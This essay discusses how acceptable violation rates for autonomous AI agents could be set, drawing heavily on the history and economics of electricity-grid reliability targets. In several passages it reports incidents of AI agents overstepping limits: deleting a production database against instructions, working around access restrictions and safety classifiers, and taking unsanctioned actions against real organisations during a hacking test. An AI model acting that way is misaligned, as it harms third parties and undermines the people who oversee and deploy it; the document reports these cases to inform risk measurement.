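# How acceptable failure probabilities for autonomous AI agents could be set and justified

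## What a failure probability target for an AI agent says

An autonomous AI agent is software that uses a language model to plan a task and then carries it out with tools, such as a web browser, a database connection or a payment account, without waiting for a person to approve each step. Companies use agents to write and run code, answer customers, move money and keep records. Agents work under rules that forbid actions such as deleting data without permission, spending above a limit or reading files outside the project. No developer can promise that an agent will follow every rule every time, so anyone who deploys one accepts some rate of failure, whether or not they have written it down.

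A failure probability target is a number, written down in advance, for how often an AI agent may break its rules. Engineers in other fields have long worked to such targets. Electricity planners have set, criticized and revised numerical reliability targets since the 1940s, and their arguments are closely relevant to what a target for agents could mean and who could defend it.

### Agents, constraints and the missing zero

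*ASTELD* (2026), a scheme for classifying agents, defines an agent as a system that keeps a persistent state across interactions, forms multi-step plans towards a user's goal, calls external tools to carry them out, and has enough autonomy to act without approval at every step. Autonomy matters most for a failure target because a person who reviews each action before it takes effect catches some of the agent's errors, and without that review those errors take effect. Autonomy comes in degrees, and *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions, notes that most agents in use are not fully autonomous.

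A failure target applies to a deployment rather than a model, because an agent's tools determine what it can do and its autonomy depends on how someone has configured it. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 agent tools, gives the example that a chatbot can describe an investment strategy, whereas an agent with the right tools can place the trades. A model with read-only access and the same model with a company credit card therefore need separate targets.

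A constraint is a rule that the agent must not break, and breaking one is a constraint violation. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents in a simulated customer service job that involved issuing refunds and changing bookings. They checked four constraints: make no unauthorised changes, get transaction amounts right, verify the customer's identity, and resist attempts to talk the agent out of company policy. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation in every model.

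Cases outside the laboratory vary more. Rabanser and colleagues cite a coding assistant from Replit that deleted a production database despite instructions not to. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes its Claude models submitting a sensitive form on a real website and working around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. The company judged that these cases had minimal impact.

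An agent can fail at its task harmlessly or complete it by breaking a rule, so a violation is different from a task failure. The useful unit to count is the consequential action, meaning one that could do real harm if it broke a rule, such as issuing a refund or deleting a record. Looking up a public web page can hardly hurt anyone, so it doesn't need to be counted.

The target is set above zero because a language model draws each word, or piece of a word, from a probability distribution, so the same request can lead to different actions on different occasions. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Mohandas, 2026) treats the output for a given input as a random draw. An indicator H equals 1 if the output breaks a constraint and 0 if it does not, and the violation probability is the chance that H equals 1.

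Whether an agent will fail remains uncertain even with the model's randomness turned off. Rabanser and colleagues ran every task five times, with the randomness setting at zero on the models that let users control it. Agents that could solve a task still often failed to solve it every time. Rounding in the arithmetic and changes in server load are enough to change the course of a long chain of decisions. Even a perfectly repeatable agent would meet requests, websites and error messages that no test had contained.

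Rabanser and colleagues found markedly lower violation rates in the most recent models, but violations still occurred. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. A deployer can bring the rate of one particular violation close to zero by removing the tool that makes it possible. This is a safeguard, meaning anything that lowers the violation rate but has a drawback. For example, removing an agent's delete permission prevents nearly all wrongful deletions, but it also stops the agent from making legitimate ones.

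### A risk budget and its exposure

If zero is not on offer, the alternative is a limit on probability. Operations researchers call such a limit a chance constraint. In its simplest form it reads

P(violation) ≤ ε

where ε (epsilon) is a small number such as 0.001. Mohandas calls ε a risk budget, the largest violation frequency that a deployer will tolerate for a given input under repeated use. Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, a framework for monitoring AI systems in operation, use the same term for a cap on expected harm, and then require that the system stay under the cap with probability at least 1 − δ over a fixed number of future steps. (They add that an organisation should first check that the law permits the use at all. A budget cannot make a prohibited use acceptable.) In general, then, a risk budget is the largest probability, count or cost of violations allowed over a stated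 amount of activity or time. That amount is the exposure.

The inequality has no definite meaning unless the exposure is stated. "A 0.001 chance of a violation" could refer to one action, one task, one year of service or the whole working life of ten thousand agents, and the strictest of these readings is millions of times stricter than the loosest. Aviation avoids this ambiguity by stating the unit. Rabanser and colleagues report that the American regulator's target is one catastrophic error per billion flight hours.

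AI developers already publish failure rates, and these show how much the choice of unit can change the number. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that its internal monitoring of Claude Opus 5 had caught attempts to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions and, more rarely, to access a service illegitimately. These attempts occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, where a completion is a single response from the model. Anthropic called this rate comparable to that of another of its models, Claude Mythos 5.

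The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access on and the usual cyber safeguards off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. The same model therefore has one violation rate below 1 in 10,000 and another of about 1 in 5. Both can be correct, because a run contains many completions, a hacking exercise is more likely to lead to violations than office work, and the two counts define a violation differently.

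The choice of denominator can change a measured failure rate even when the agent's behaviour stays the same. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three cases of unauthorised access to outside systems. It later found a fourth that the scan had missed, and widened the search to about 481 million transcripts of many kinds, which turned up no further case of similar severity. The rate is one per 47,000 transcripts if calculated from the first scan, and about one per 120 million if all four cases are divided by the larger total. The second rate is about 2,500 times lower, mostly because it includes a vast number of transcripts in which such an incident was unlikely. Restricting the count to consequential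 actions is meant to prevent this dilution.

The meaning of a violation target also depends on whether it counts attempts that a safeguard blocks and how it counts several violations in the same task. Anthropic's monitoring figures include attempts, whereas Mohandas bounds the violation rate only among the outputs that the system returns to the user. The compliance score of Rabanser and colleagues is the share of tasks with no violation, so a task with five violations counts the same as a task with one.

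A usable reliability target therefore has to specify the event, the unit, the period, and whether it covers one agent or a whole fleet.

### A million actions a year

Suppose a company runs an agent that handles customer accounts and takes 1,000,000 consequential actions a year. The table converts three violation rates per action into other units. The third column assumes violations are independent.

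| Violation rate per action | Expected violations a year | Chance of at least one in a year | Expected violations a year, 1,000 such agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | over 99.99% | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 63% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% | 100 |

At a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, the agent keeps its rules 99.999% of the time but still breaks one about every five weeks. To average one violation in ten years, the company needs a rate of 1 in 10,000,000, a hundred times lower. An agent that meets that average exactly has a 37% chance of no violations in a given decade and a 26% chance of two or more.

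The unit also determines how many violations are allowed as use grows. Under a per-action target, a company that doubles the agent's workload may double the number of violations and remain compliant. Under an annual target, it must halve the rate per action or forgo the increase. A thousand agents that each meet the one-in-ten-years standard will together produce about a hundred violations a year. Holding the whole fleet to one violation in ten years would require a rate of one violation per 10 billion actions.

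Clustering of violations changes the table's chances of "at least one" but not its expected counts. Copies of one model share its flaws, and a bad update or a malicious web page could set off many violations at once, which engineers call a common-cause failure. A hundred violations in one afternoon every thousand years and a single violation every ten years have the same average, but the chance of at least one violation in a given year is much lower in the first case.

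### Splitting a budget over many steps

A deployer who starts from a yearly budget has to work backwards to a limit for each action. The standard tool is the union bound, a basic inequality of probability theory:

P(A₁ or A₂ or … or Aₙ) ≤ P(A₁) + P(A₂) + … + P(Aₙ)

The chance that at least one of several bad events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances. So if the limits on each step's chance of failure add up to δ, the chance of any failure over the whole period is at most δ, even if the deployer doesn't know how the failures depend on one another.

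Banerjee and Raju use this reasoning in their main guarantee. They track three sources of risk (the datasets, the hardware and the model) over T future steps, so there are 3T occasions on which a source could exceed its cap. The simplest allocation gives each occasion an equal share of the total failure probability δ, which is δ/(3T). For a total of 1% over 100 steps, each share is 0.01/300, or 1 in 30,000. The guarantee also requires the monitor's estimate of the probability on each occasion, plus the possible error in that estimate, to be no larger than that occasion's share. In this example, a monitor whose estimates could be off by 1 in 10,000 cannot support the guarantee.

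For the account agent, only one type of violation counts. If the chance of any violation in the year is limited to 10%, spreading that limit evenly over 1,000,000 actions allows a 1 in 10,000,000 chance of a violation per action.

Because the bound is general, it permits a somewhat lower rate per action than necessary, by an amount that depends on the case. When violations are independent and the budget is small, the difference is slight. The account agent would have a 9.5% chance of a violation rather than 10%, and an exact calculation would permit a rate per action only 5% higher. With a yearly budget of 50%, the exact calculation would permit a rate 39% higher.

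Clustering makes the gap much wider. If violations always come in bursts of 100, an average of 0.1 violations a year means one burst every thousand years on average, so the true chance of a year with any violations is 0.1%, while the bound gives 10%. Treating all of that gap as a safety margin would be rash, though, because each burst does as much damage as 100 separate violations.

Splitting the failure budget equally can waste more of it than the inequality does. Suppose 990,000 of the agent's actions are routine record updates, which fail once in a billion times without any special care, and 10,000 are deletions, which are hard to get right. Equal shares limit the deletions to a failure rate of 1 in 10,000,000, but the updates use only about 1% of the budget. If the deletions got the rest, they could fail at a rate of roughly 1 in 100,000, about a hundred times more often, with the same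 yearly guarantee. Banerjee and Raju acknowledge that the uniform split is easy to implement but need not be efficient, and that a deployer with better information can allocate unevenly. An efficient allocation depends on what safeguards cost, because the budget is best used where they are most expensive.

### The electricity grid as a comparison

Power systems must match supply to demand from moment to moment. A generation shortage occurs when the available power plants cannot meet demand, typically because several are out of service during a heatwave or cold spell. The grid operator then orders controlled cuts, disconnecting some groups of customers, often in rotation, to keep the rest of the system running. A blackout, in the strict sense, is an uncontrolled collapse in which one failure triggers the next and whole regions lose power. The targets discussed here cover generation shortages,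 but not blackouts or the fallen branches and broken local lines that cause most of the outages households notice.

Three measures are common in electricity planning. Loss of load expectation (LOLE) is the expected number of days, or hours, per year in which available plants cannot meet demand. Expected unserved energy (EUE) is the expected amount of electricity demanded but not supplied in a year. Value of lost load (VOLL) is the estimated cost to customers of each unit of electricity not supplied. The best-known target, which became customary in North America by the 1960s, is an LOLE of one day in ten years. Singh (2026), in *Relationship between Loss of Load Expectation and Frequency of Load Loss Events*, converts this target into a daily probability of about 0.00027 (0.1 divided by 365). Singh also lists what LOLE leaves out, including the size and duration of shortages.

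Many planners mistakenly took "one day in ten years" to mean 24 hours in ten years, or 2.4 hours a year. *Clarifying the Interpretation and Use of the LOLE Resource Adequacy Metric* (Stephen, Tindemans and colleagues, 2022), written for an IEEE working group, explains why the two differ. LOLE counts periods in which a shortage occurs at some point, so a day with one bad hour counts the same as a day with twenty. A system that allows 24 bad hours in ten years could have shortages on 24 separate days, so it is generally less reliable than one that allows a single day of shortage. There is usually no exact conversion between the two, because it depends on how the bad hours cluster. Targets for AI agents raise the same problem. If an agent deletes 400 customer records in an afternoon without permission, the target needs to have specified in advance whether that is one violation or 400.

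The two cases are alike in more than their arithmetic. Both involve failures that are rare by design, and protection that is expensive but seldom needed. A reserve plant may run only a few days a year, and a human reviewer may approve thousands of actions in a row without finding a fault. The harm also falls on people who did not choose the level of protection. Customers lose power in a shortage because of decisions planners made years earlier, and the organisations whose systems Claude entered had no part in setting up the tests.

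The differences matter as much, and most of them make a target harder to set and justify for an agent. Planners hold long outage records for each type of plant, while a developer may replace a model within months and leave its record out of date. Unserved electricity is measured in a single unit, the megawatt-hour, even if its value varies between a hospital and an empty office. Harm from agents has no common unit and ranges from a wrongly submitted form to a lost database. A grid operator decides how deep a controlled cut goes and whom it affects, but nobody sets such limits on an agent's violation. Attackers can also search for inputs on which an agent fails, so the failure rate depends partly on their effort. Setting a target is easier for agents in one respect, because a deployer can have them decline doubtful tasks, often with little loss, while a grid operator who declines to serve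 demand causes the failure that the target counts.

### Four views and four disputes

Views on such targets, for power grids or for AI, fall roughly into four groups. The first is to adopt a number by expert judgement and keep to it, as North American grid planners did with one day in ten years. The second is to derive the number from costs, accepting violations up to the point where preventing one more would cost more than the harm it avoids. The third is to set separate limits for rare, severe failures, on the grounds that any single average hides the failures that matter most. The fourth is to set no binding number and govern agents through required safeguards, monitoring and liability. A regulator could combine some of these, for example by adopting a conventional target for ordinary violations and a separate limit for catastrophic ones.

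People disagree on four questions about failure probability targets. The first is whether a number set by convention is arbitrary, or whether long use and later checking can justify it. The second is whether anyone can put a price on the harm an agent does, which ranges from a wrong refund to a breach of someone else's systems. The third is whether anyone can know a violation rate as low as 1 in 10,000,000 well enough to enforce it. The fourth is who should set the number and when it should change, given that the developer, the deployer and the people at risk want different things from it.

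## Adopting a number by expert judgement

North American grid planners got their target from experienced engineers, who proposed figures, borrowed one another's and eventually stopped justifying them. *Early Evolution of LOLP* (Billinton and Chu, 2015) traces how the loss of load probability (LOLP), which planners now mostly call LOLE, grew from a concept into a standard that the industry has accepted for more than 50 years. Their slides on the same material, *Early History on the Application of Probability Methods*, list the number each early paper used and any reason its author gave.

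### From four papers to one number

In 1947 the American Institute of Electrical Engineers held a session in Chicago on using probability theory to decide how much spare generating capacity a utility needs. The basic method uses how often each plant breaks down to calculate how often too many will be down at once for the rest to meet demand.

Suppose a utility has ten plants of 100 megawatts each and a peak demand of 700 megawatts every day. Each plant is out of service on 5% of days, independently of the others. The utility runs short when four or more plants are out, and the binomial formula gives a probability of about 0.001 a day for this, or one day in 2.7 years. An eleventh plant cuts the probability to about 0.0001, or one day in 24 years. The formula cannot determine whether the eleventh plant is worth building.

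The four main papers of 1947 all treated the right level as a matter of personal judgement and local conditions. G. Calabrese worked examples at daily probabilities of 0.001, 0.0001 and 0.00001, or from one day in about three years to one day in about 270 years. W. J. Lyman measured outages in megawatts and did not use loss-of-load probability. H. P. Seelye suggested that a shortage every 20, 30 or 50 years might be reasonable. E. S. Loane and C. W. Watchorn treated anything between one day in 27 years and one day in 88 years as acceptable, and implied that one day in 8.66 years was perhaps undesirable.

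Watchorn, who worked for the Pennsylvania Water and Power Company in Baltimore, kept writing on the subject for almost twenty years. By 1950 he considered one day in 8 to 10 years reasonable, and his worked example used 8.66 years, a figure he had doubted three years before. In 1951 he settled on one day in ten years, which he introduced with the words "It is believed" and did not support with a calculation.

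The change may be smaller than it looks. Watchorn's 1950 figure was for studies that allow for errors in forecasting demand, and Billinton and Chu point out that this raises the calculated risk of the same system. In the eleven-plant example, if peak demand is equally likely to be 600, 700 or 800 megawatts, the calculated risk rises from one day in 24 years to one day in five years with the same plants. If Watchorn's 1947 figures left forecast errors out, his earlier figure of one day in 27 years and his later one of one day in ten years could apply to much the same grid. Billinton and Chu found no explanation of the choice in his papers, so this remains a guess.

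Other engineers proposed different numbers. M. J. Steinberg used one day in seven years in 1950, and in 1956 he and V. M. Cook defended it as a judgement that generally agreed with the views of other companies using the method. Calabrese preferred one day in 50 years, counting only the shortages that remained after a utility had lowered its voltage to reduce demand. H. Halperin and H. A. Adler proposed a limit of once in five years, without voltage reduction, and called it "based essentially on judgement". The definition of a day also varied, and one 1958 paper counted only the 253 weekdays in a year. Still, the proposals converged on intervals of 5 to 15 years during the 1950s and 5 to 10 years by 1960.

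L. K. Kirchmayer and colleagues used one day in ten years in a 1957 paper, but they were among the few who asked for a better standard, one that balanced the losses from shortages against the cost of preventing them. Watchorn replied that one day in ten years was fairly close to what such a standard would give, but again did not show why. In 1960 a working group of the Institute compared three ways of measuring reliability on the same problem and did not recommend a number. It wrote that choosing a level requires at some point "the exercise of informed judgement".

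In his comments on that report, Watchorn called one day in ten years generally accepted, but added that the savings might justify breaking with the tradition. By 1964 he was quoting the figure without qualification, and nearly everyone else was using it too.

Stakeholders of the grid operator PJM did not formally approve the target of one day in ten years until the early 1970s, according to *Education*, a presentation for PJM (Rocha Garrido, 2022). In the mid-1990s they approved a stricter target, one day in 25 years, for local areas within the grid. PJM knows of no study that justifies one day in ten years by comparing its costs with its benefits.

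### Britain's winter standard

Until privatisation in 1990, a nationalised industry planned the power stations of England and Wales, and it worked to a number of its own. As Dent, Bell and colleagues (2010), in *The Role of Risk Modelling in the Great Britain Transmission Planning*, reconstruct it, planners looking seven years ahead accepted a 3% chance of having to disconnect customers at the winter peak. (IESIS's *System Security*, a page from a Scottish engineering institution, gives the figure as four winters in a hundred.)

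Planners expressed that risk as a planning margin, the amount by which installed capacity should exceed expected peak demand. The margin was 28%, most of which made up for plant expected to be unavailable at the peak. Planners assumed that 85% of capacity would be available, so 128 units of plant would deliver about 109 units of power against an expected demand of 100. The nine surplus units, together with a 7.5% cut in demand that engineers could make by lowering voltage and frequency, had to cover breakdowns, cold weather and forecasting errors. Forecasting was the largest uncertainty, with a standard deviation of 9% of demand, compared with just under 4% each for the weather and plant availability.

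The 3% therefore mostly reflected how poorly anyone could predict demand seven years ahead, and was not a prediction of how often customers would lose power. Dent and colleagues add that if a shortage had begun to look likely, the industry would have built gas turbines, which are much quicker to build than large power stations. The calculation left out that option.

In Hansard (1969), the official record of the British Parliament, the minister gives the margin as 17%, six years ahead. A week later a member of Parliament pressed for 14%, and the government replied that it planned no change but kept the margin under review (Hansard, 1969). By 1980 the margin had risen to 28%. When the government was pressed in 1981 to adopt 15%, the minister passed on advice from the Central Electricity Generating Board, which ran the system, that so low a margin would create an unacceptable risk of failing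 to meet winter demand. The reply in Hansard (1981) gives no probability and no estimate of the saving, although the question had asked for one.

A 1986 proposal based on a cost-benefit analysis would have raised the accepted risk from 3% to 9% and lowered the margin to 24%. The details of the analysis have not survived. National Grid ESO's *Chapter Specific Terminology* (2011) states that the board's margin was "some 24 per cent", which suggests that the change was adopted.

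Dent and colleagues conclude that the standard's real justification was its decades of delivering enough security at an acceptable cost, rather than its headline figure. If it had kept failing, people would have changed it. They take the same view of a later rule for short-term reserves, under which Britain's system operator bought enough reserve to leave a 1 in 365 chance of running out in any half hour. That figure plainly came from the number of days in a year. Taken literally, it implies 24 hours of reserve shortage a year, but the actual total was typically a few hours.

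A good record of this kind is evidence that a standard was strict enough, but much weaker evidence that it was not too strict, because nobody observes how a cheaper system would have performed in the same winters. The 1986 proposal implied that customers had been paying for more protection than they needed.

### Why a convention can be reasonable

There is a serious case for choosing a number by expert judgement, even though the process looks casual in both histories and critics call the result arbitrary.

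Experienced engineers know things that their models leave out. British planners, for example, knew that they could build gas turbines quickly and could usually import power from Scotland or France when demand was high. Judgement can also be needed even when better methods are available. Ontario Hydro carried out a full cost study and still needed judgement to pick a point from it. The engineers of the 1950s had evidence to support their judgement. Their Institute published statistics on plant failures in 1949, 1954 and 1957, and a 1960 study covered five years of data on 387 hydroelectric units. But AI models rarely stay in use long enough to build up such a record, so deferring to experts is harder to defend for agents.

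A second argument concerns utilities that connect their grids, the subject of Watchorn's *The Determination and Allocation of the Capacity Benefits* (1950). Connected utilities can cover for each other's breakdowns, so together they need fewer plants, and they have to agree on how to divide the saving. That is difficult unless they first agree on how reliable each of them should be, because a utility that plans for less reliability can depend on the others' plants. Requiring the same reserve margin of every utility would not make them equally reliable. *Part 4 Loss of Load Probability* (powerquality.blog, 2021) explains that one utility might need a 20% margin and another 30% to reach the same LOLP, depending on their plants and customers.

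Four large American grid operators (PJM and its counterparts in the Midwest, New York and New England) now limit expected supply shortfalls to 0.1 days a year. The Southwest Power Pool uses 2.4 hours a year, a common misreading of that target. Rocha Garrido calculates that 0.1 days a year on PJM's system corresponds to about 0.36 hours, so a limit of 2.4 hours would allow nearly seven times as many hours of shortfall. Neighbouring operators that want the benefit of a common number must also define it the same way.

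A common target would also help companies whose agents deal with one another. A retailer that lets a supplier's agent place and cancel orders in its system is exposed to that agent's violations, and the two firms could write the target into their contract. Those who invest in safeguards would benefit too. A power station takes years to build and decades to pay off, and its owners can probably cope better with a target that is slightly wrong than with one that keeps changing. Training human reviewers and building approval systems take less time, but the same reasoning applies.

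People can also see whether a system is getting better or worse if the number and the method of calculation both stay fixed. Billinton and Chu warn that anyone who uses the figure of one day in ten years should state which factors the study includes.

The best argument for adopting a number by expert judgement may be that companies need one before the data exist. Utilities in the 1950s had to decide how many plants to build with little good data on what shortages cost their customers. Much of that data came decades later, including from a University of Saskatchewan group that sent out about 50,000 questionnaires over 12 years. Companies deploying agents today are in roughly the same position. While they wait for data, they can use a provisional number or run agents without one. The danger is that a provisional number becomes permanent. Stephen and colleagues, summarising the same history,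 observe that early authors tied the target to the operator's tolerance for risk and to a balance of costs and benefits, while later ones tended to take it as given.

The exact number may also matter less than the arguments over it suggest. In the ten-plant example, adding one plant makes the interval between shortages nine times longer, so moving from Steinberg's seven years to Watchorn's ten would take much less than one extra plant. Similarly, in the British figures, tripling the accepted risk would have reduced the margin by only four percentage points. Where a small addition to protection reduces risk this much, a disagreement among experts of up to a factor of two has little effect on cost. This will hold for some agents. For example, if a second automated check catches nine violations in ten, meeting a target ten times stricter requires only one more check. It will not hold where the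 only way to make the next improvement is to take the task away from the agent.

### Limits for AI systems

*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) sets the most explicit AI counterpart to these targets, a "failure budget" for each type of use. The budget is a maximum number of failures per 1,000 requests, weighted by severity. A critical failure counts as 3, a high-severity one as 2, a medium one as 1 and a low one as 0.5. The last column of the table converts each limit into the number of critical failures it would allow if no other failures occurred.

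| Class | Example uses | Limit per 1,000 requests (weighted) | Critical failures allowed per 100,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision-critical | Credit decisions, medical triage, legal filing | 1 | 33 |
| Customer-facing | Customer service, claims assistance | 5 | 167 |
| Internal productivity | Internal search, code review | 20 | 667 |
| Experimental | Prototypes, sandbox tests | 100 | 3,333 |

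Bajaj describes the classes as calibrated against regulated practice, but offers a specific basis only for the strictest. It corresponds to the high-risk category of the EU's AI Act, and Bajaj calls a 0.1% rate of undetected failures "consistent with" the Basel rules on banks' use of models and with a British consumer protection standard. The reference given for the Basel rules is actually to the EU's regulation on the digital resilience of financial firms. Bajaj justifies the experimental class's limit by saying that failures there harm nobody outside, which explains why the limit can be loose but not why it is 100. Bajaj gives no reason for the limits of 5 and 20, or for the severity weights, which count a critical failure as three medium ones.

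The strictest limit, for the decision-critical class, is also very loose for the account agent in the running example. If each of the agent's 1,000,000 consequential actions a year counts as one request, the limit allows 333 critical violations a year. A limit of one violation in ten years would be more than 3,000 times stricter. Bajaj lists agents as an open problem for the framework, so this comparison goes beyond the framework's purpose, but it shows why borrowing the numbers for agents would be risky.

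The paper's own example also contains an arithmetic error. A credit assistant handles 100,000 requests in a month and has one critical and one high-severity failure. Together these count as 5 weighted failures, or 0.05 per 1,000 requests, which is 5% of the budget, but Bajaj's table gives 50% and a warning status. The budget also counts only the failures someone observes, and Bajaj found that 19 of 36 publicly documented AI incidents had set off no alert.

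The proposal's procedure is the part a company could usefully adopt. Legal, compliance, product and engineering staff agree which class a use belongs to before anyone chooses a model, so they cannot set the limit to match what a favoured model achieves.

The AI developer xAI published limits of its own in August 2025, which the blog post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* quotes. Before deployment, a model had to give dishonest answers less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure, and answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries. These limits apply to a model's answers on a test, so they are not violation rates for a working agent. xAI (2025) observes that it is difficult to anticipate everything people will do with a model, which is a good reason for the deployer, who knows the use, to set a target as well.

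The post calls the thresholds nearly meaningless as evidence of safety. It also criticises xAI for writing that one model's MASK results raised no serious concern because the model was intended for coding agents and few people would use it as a general assistant. The published limit had no exception for coding models. The British generating board, by contrast, kept its margin when politicians pushed for a lower one. Most of the benefits of a convention, for neighbours, investors and anyone comparing one year with the next, depend on the organisation keeping to it under pressure.

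Other recent proposals concentrate on what should happen as an agent uses up its error budget. *The CASE Framework* (2026) borrows this idea from site reliability engineering, the discipline of keeping large online services running. A company sets a target success rate for a set of decisions, and the budget is the number of failures that target allows. With a target of 99.9% over 100,000 decisions, the agent may fail 100 times. Violations of scope and policy count as failures, along with ordinary errors. While plenty of the budget remains, the company lets the agent do more on its own. As the budget runs down, the company sends more decisions to human reviewers, and once the budget is gone, it stops expanding the agent's role.

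*Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (2026) applies a risk budget within a single task. Before each step, the system compares the step's estimated tail risk, the risk of a rare but severe outcome, with the remaining budget. If the estimate exceeds what remains, the system rejects the step, returns to the previous state and tries another action.

Both mechanisms give a target practical consequences, which the standard of one day in ten years had only once grid operators adopted it. Both also need someone to choose the size of the budget, and a company with no better information will have to do so by judgement, as Watchorn did. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) proposes setting budgets for money, risk and human attention, then choosing the way of working with the highest expected value after subtracting the cost of computing, the expected loss from failures and the cost of people's time. A company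 that can estimate those terms can start without an agreed failure rate, provided it can put a price on each failure.

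## Deriving the number from costs

European governments now calculate the kind of cost-based standard that Kirchmayer and colleagues asked for in 1957. The calculation requires the cost of protecting against failure and the cost of failure itself, which is much harder to determine.

### The rule for power stations

The price of protection is the cost of new entry (CONE), the yearly cost of adding one unit of generating capacity. The price of failure is the value of lost load (VOLL) for each megawatt-hour not supplied.

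Suppose a planner is deciding whether to add one more megawatt of capacity. In most hours it makes no difference to reliability, because the existing plants can meet demand. In an hour of shortage it supplies one megawatt-hour that customers would otherwise lose. The expected number of megawatt-hours it saves in a year therefore equals the expected number of shortage hours, which is the LOLE measured in hours. The yearly benefit is LOLE × VOLL and the yearly cost is CONE.

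The planner should keep adding capacity while the benefit exceeds the cost. Each addition leaves fewer hours of shortage, so the next one is worth less, and the planner should stop when

LOLE × VOLL = CONE, or LOLE = CONE / VOLL

*Resource Adequacy and Capacity Procurement* (Dent, Sanchez and colleagues, 2023) reaches the same result by minimising the total cost, CONE × r + VOLL × EUE(r), where r is the amount of new capacity and EUE(r) is the expected unserved energy that remains. One more megawatt reduces the unserved energy by the LOLE, so the total stops falling when LOLE equals CONE / VOLL. The derivation assumes that the new capacity is small compared with the existing system and includes no wind farms or storage. A new wind farm tends to have little wind when the others do, so it contributes less during shortages.

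### Britain's three hours

The UK government's *Reliability Standard Methodology* (2013) puts official figures into the formula. The cheapest new plant for occasional use is a simple gas turbine, whose owner needs about £47,180 a year per megawatt of capacity. That estimate assumes a 25-year life, a 7.5% return and no income from selling electricity. The VOLL is £16,950 per megawatt-hour. Dividing £47,180 by £16,950 gives 2.78 hours a year, and Britain's legal standard is three hours.

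On a system with five hours of shortage a year, another megawatt of capacity would save customers £84,750, well above its cost. With only one hour of shortage, it would save £16,950, little more than a third of its cost.

The government also tried lower and higher values of both inputs. The table gives the resulting hours of shortage per year.

| VOLL per megawatt-hour | CONE £31.89 per kilowatt | CONE £47.18 per kilowatt | CONE £66.21 per kilowatt |
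|---|---|---|---|
| £10,290 (households) | 3.10 | 4.59 | 6.43 |
| £16,950 (weighted average) | 1.88 | 2.78 | 3.91 |
| £35,490 (small and medium-sized firms) | 0.90 | 1.33 | 1.87 |

The highest answer is seven times the lowest, and VOLL accounts for more of that spread than CONE does. The average excludes large firms, because the government assumed they could sell reductions in their own demand or respond to high prices. The trade magazine Utility Week reports that London Economics, the consultancy that produced the VOLL figures, used a different method for industrial and commercial customers and got only £1,400. If that were the only value used, the formula would allow 34 hours of shortage a year.

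A VOLL that is reasonable for one purpose can be wrong for another. When Ofgem, the energy regulator, set a price for disconnections in the balancing market, it considered the estimate of about £17,000 but proposed £6,000. It was concerned that a very high price would create risk for companies trading there, and it expected Britain's new capacity payments to give investors most of their reason to build.

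The formula simplifies what happens in a shortage, in ways that partly offset each other. The operator can first lower the voltage, ask generators for their maximum output and call on emergency imports, so many shortages would leave nobody disconnected. Charging the full VOLL for every missing megawatt-hour therefore overstates the harm. But when the operator does have to disconnect customers, it lacks the foresight to cut exactly the right amount, as Dent and colleagues point out, so customers lose more energy than the model counts.

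Dent and colleagues also object to using an average VOLL when the operator's cuts do not distinguish between people who hardly mind an outage and people who mind a great deal. They argue that the usual calculation leaves out public confidence in the electricity supply. They think three hours of actual shortage a year would probably be politically unacceptable in Britain, since even an early warning of tight supplies can be a major news story. The Panel of Technical Experts, which reviews the British system operator's advice on capacity, wrote in 2026 that the government still needed to review the standard. The panel thought the standard might no longer match the appetite for risk reflected in the government's actual capacity targets.

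The European Union adopted a common version of the method in October 2020. According to the Belgian grid operator Elia (2024), a country's VOLL and CONE determine its LOLE target, and any shortage beyond the target leaves society worse off. The common formula has not made countries' targets comparable. According to *Security EU Electricity supply 2024* (2024), a report from ACER, the EU agency for energy regulators, countries apply the method unevenly, especially when estimating VOLL. The choice of estimation method alone can change VOLL, and therefore the target, by a factor of five.

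### Putting a price on an outage

Economists estimate VOLL mainly from surveys, from observed choices such as buying a backup generator, and from lost output. In surveys, they ask people what they would pay to avoid a described outage, or ask firms what it would cost them. The lost-output method divides the value of what firms produce by the electricity those firms use, which is how London Economics got £1,400. Some researchers also collect costs from customers who have just had an outage.

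Each method has a weakness. Survey answers do not always match what people would do, and a firm that has rarely lost power may not know what an outage would cost. Where supply is reliable, few people buy generators, even if an outage would hurt them badly. Poorer households may value reliability as much as others but have less to spend on it. Lost output can understate what a short outage costs a business.

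Even the wording of a survey question can change the estimated cost of an outage. London Economics asked people how much money they would accept to put up with an outage and how much they would pay to avoid one. The amounts they would accept were larger, as is usual. London Economics recommended using those amounts, reasoning that people regard a reliable supply as something they already own.

The largest recent exercise was in Texas, where the grid operator, ERCOT, commissioned a survey to support a new reliability standard. According to Brattle's *Value of Lost Load Study Final Report*, customers received an email between March and May 2024 with a link to a questionnaire that asked each of them about eight hypothetical outages. The outages varied in season, starting time, length, type of day and whether there was a warning. Households said whether they would pay for protection, and businesses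 estimated what the outages would cost them.

Households completed 2,991 questionnaires, a response rate of 3% to 7%, and businesses completed 1,711, a response rate of 1.2%. Only 36 came from large businesses, so the consultants added answers from a similar survey. They reweighted the results to match the Texan population. The table gives their estimates for a weekday afternoon without warning.

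| Length of outage | Households | Small businesses | Medium and large businesses | All customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | $3,964 | $666,907 | $22,721 | $35,685 |
| 4 hours | $2,039 | $253,454 | $8,064 | $13,340 |
| 16 hours | $1,091 | $239,280 | $9,463 | $13,581 |

*Dollars per megawatt-hour not supplied, 2024 prices*

Texas adopted a rounded figure of $35,000 for planning. The 95% confidence interval runs from about $25,000 to $53,000. That range alone makes the best number of shortage hours uncertain by a factor of two.

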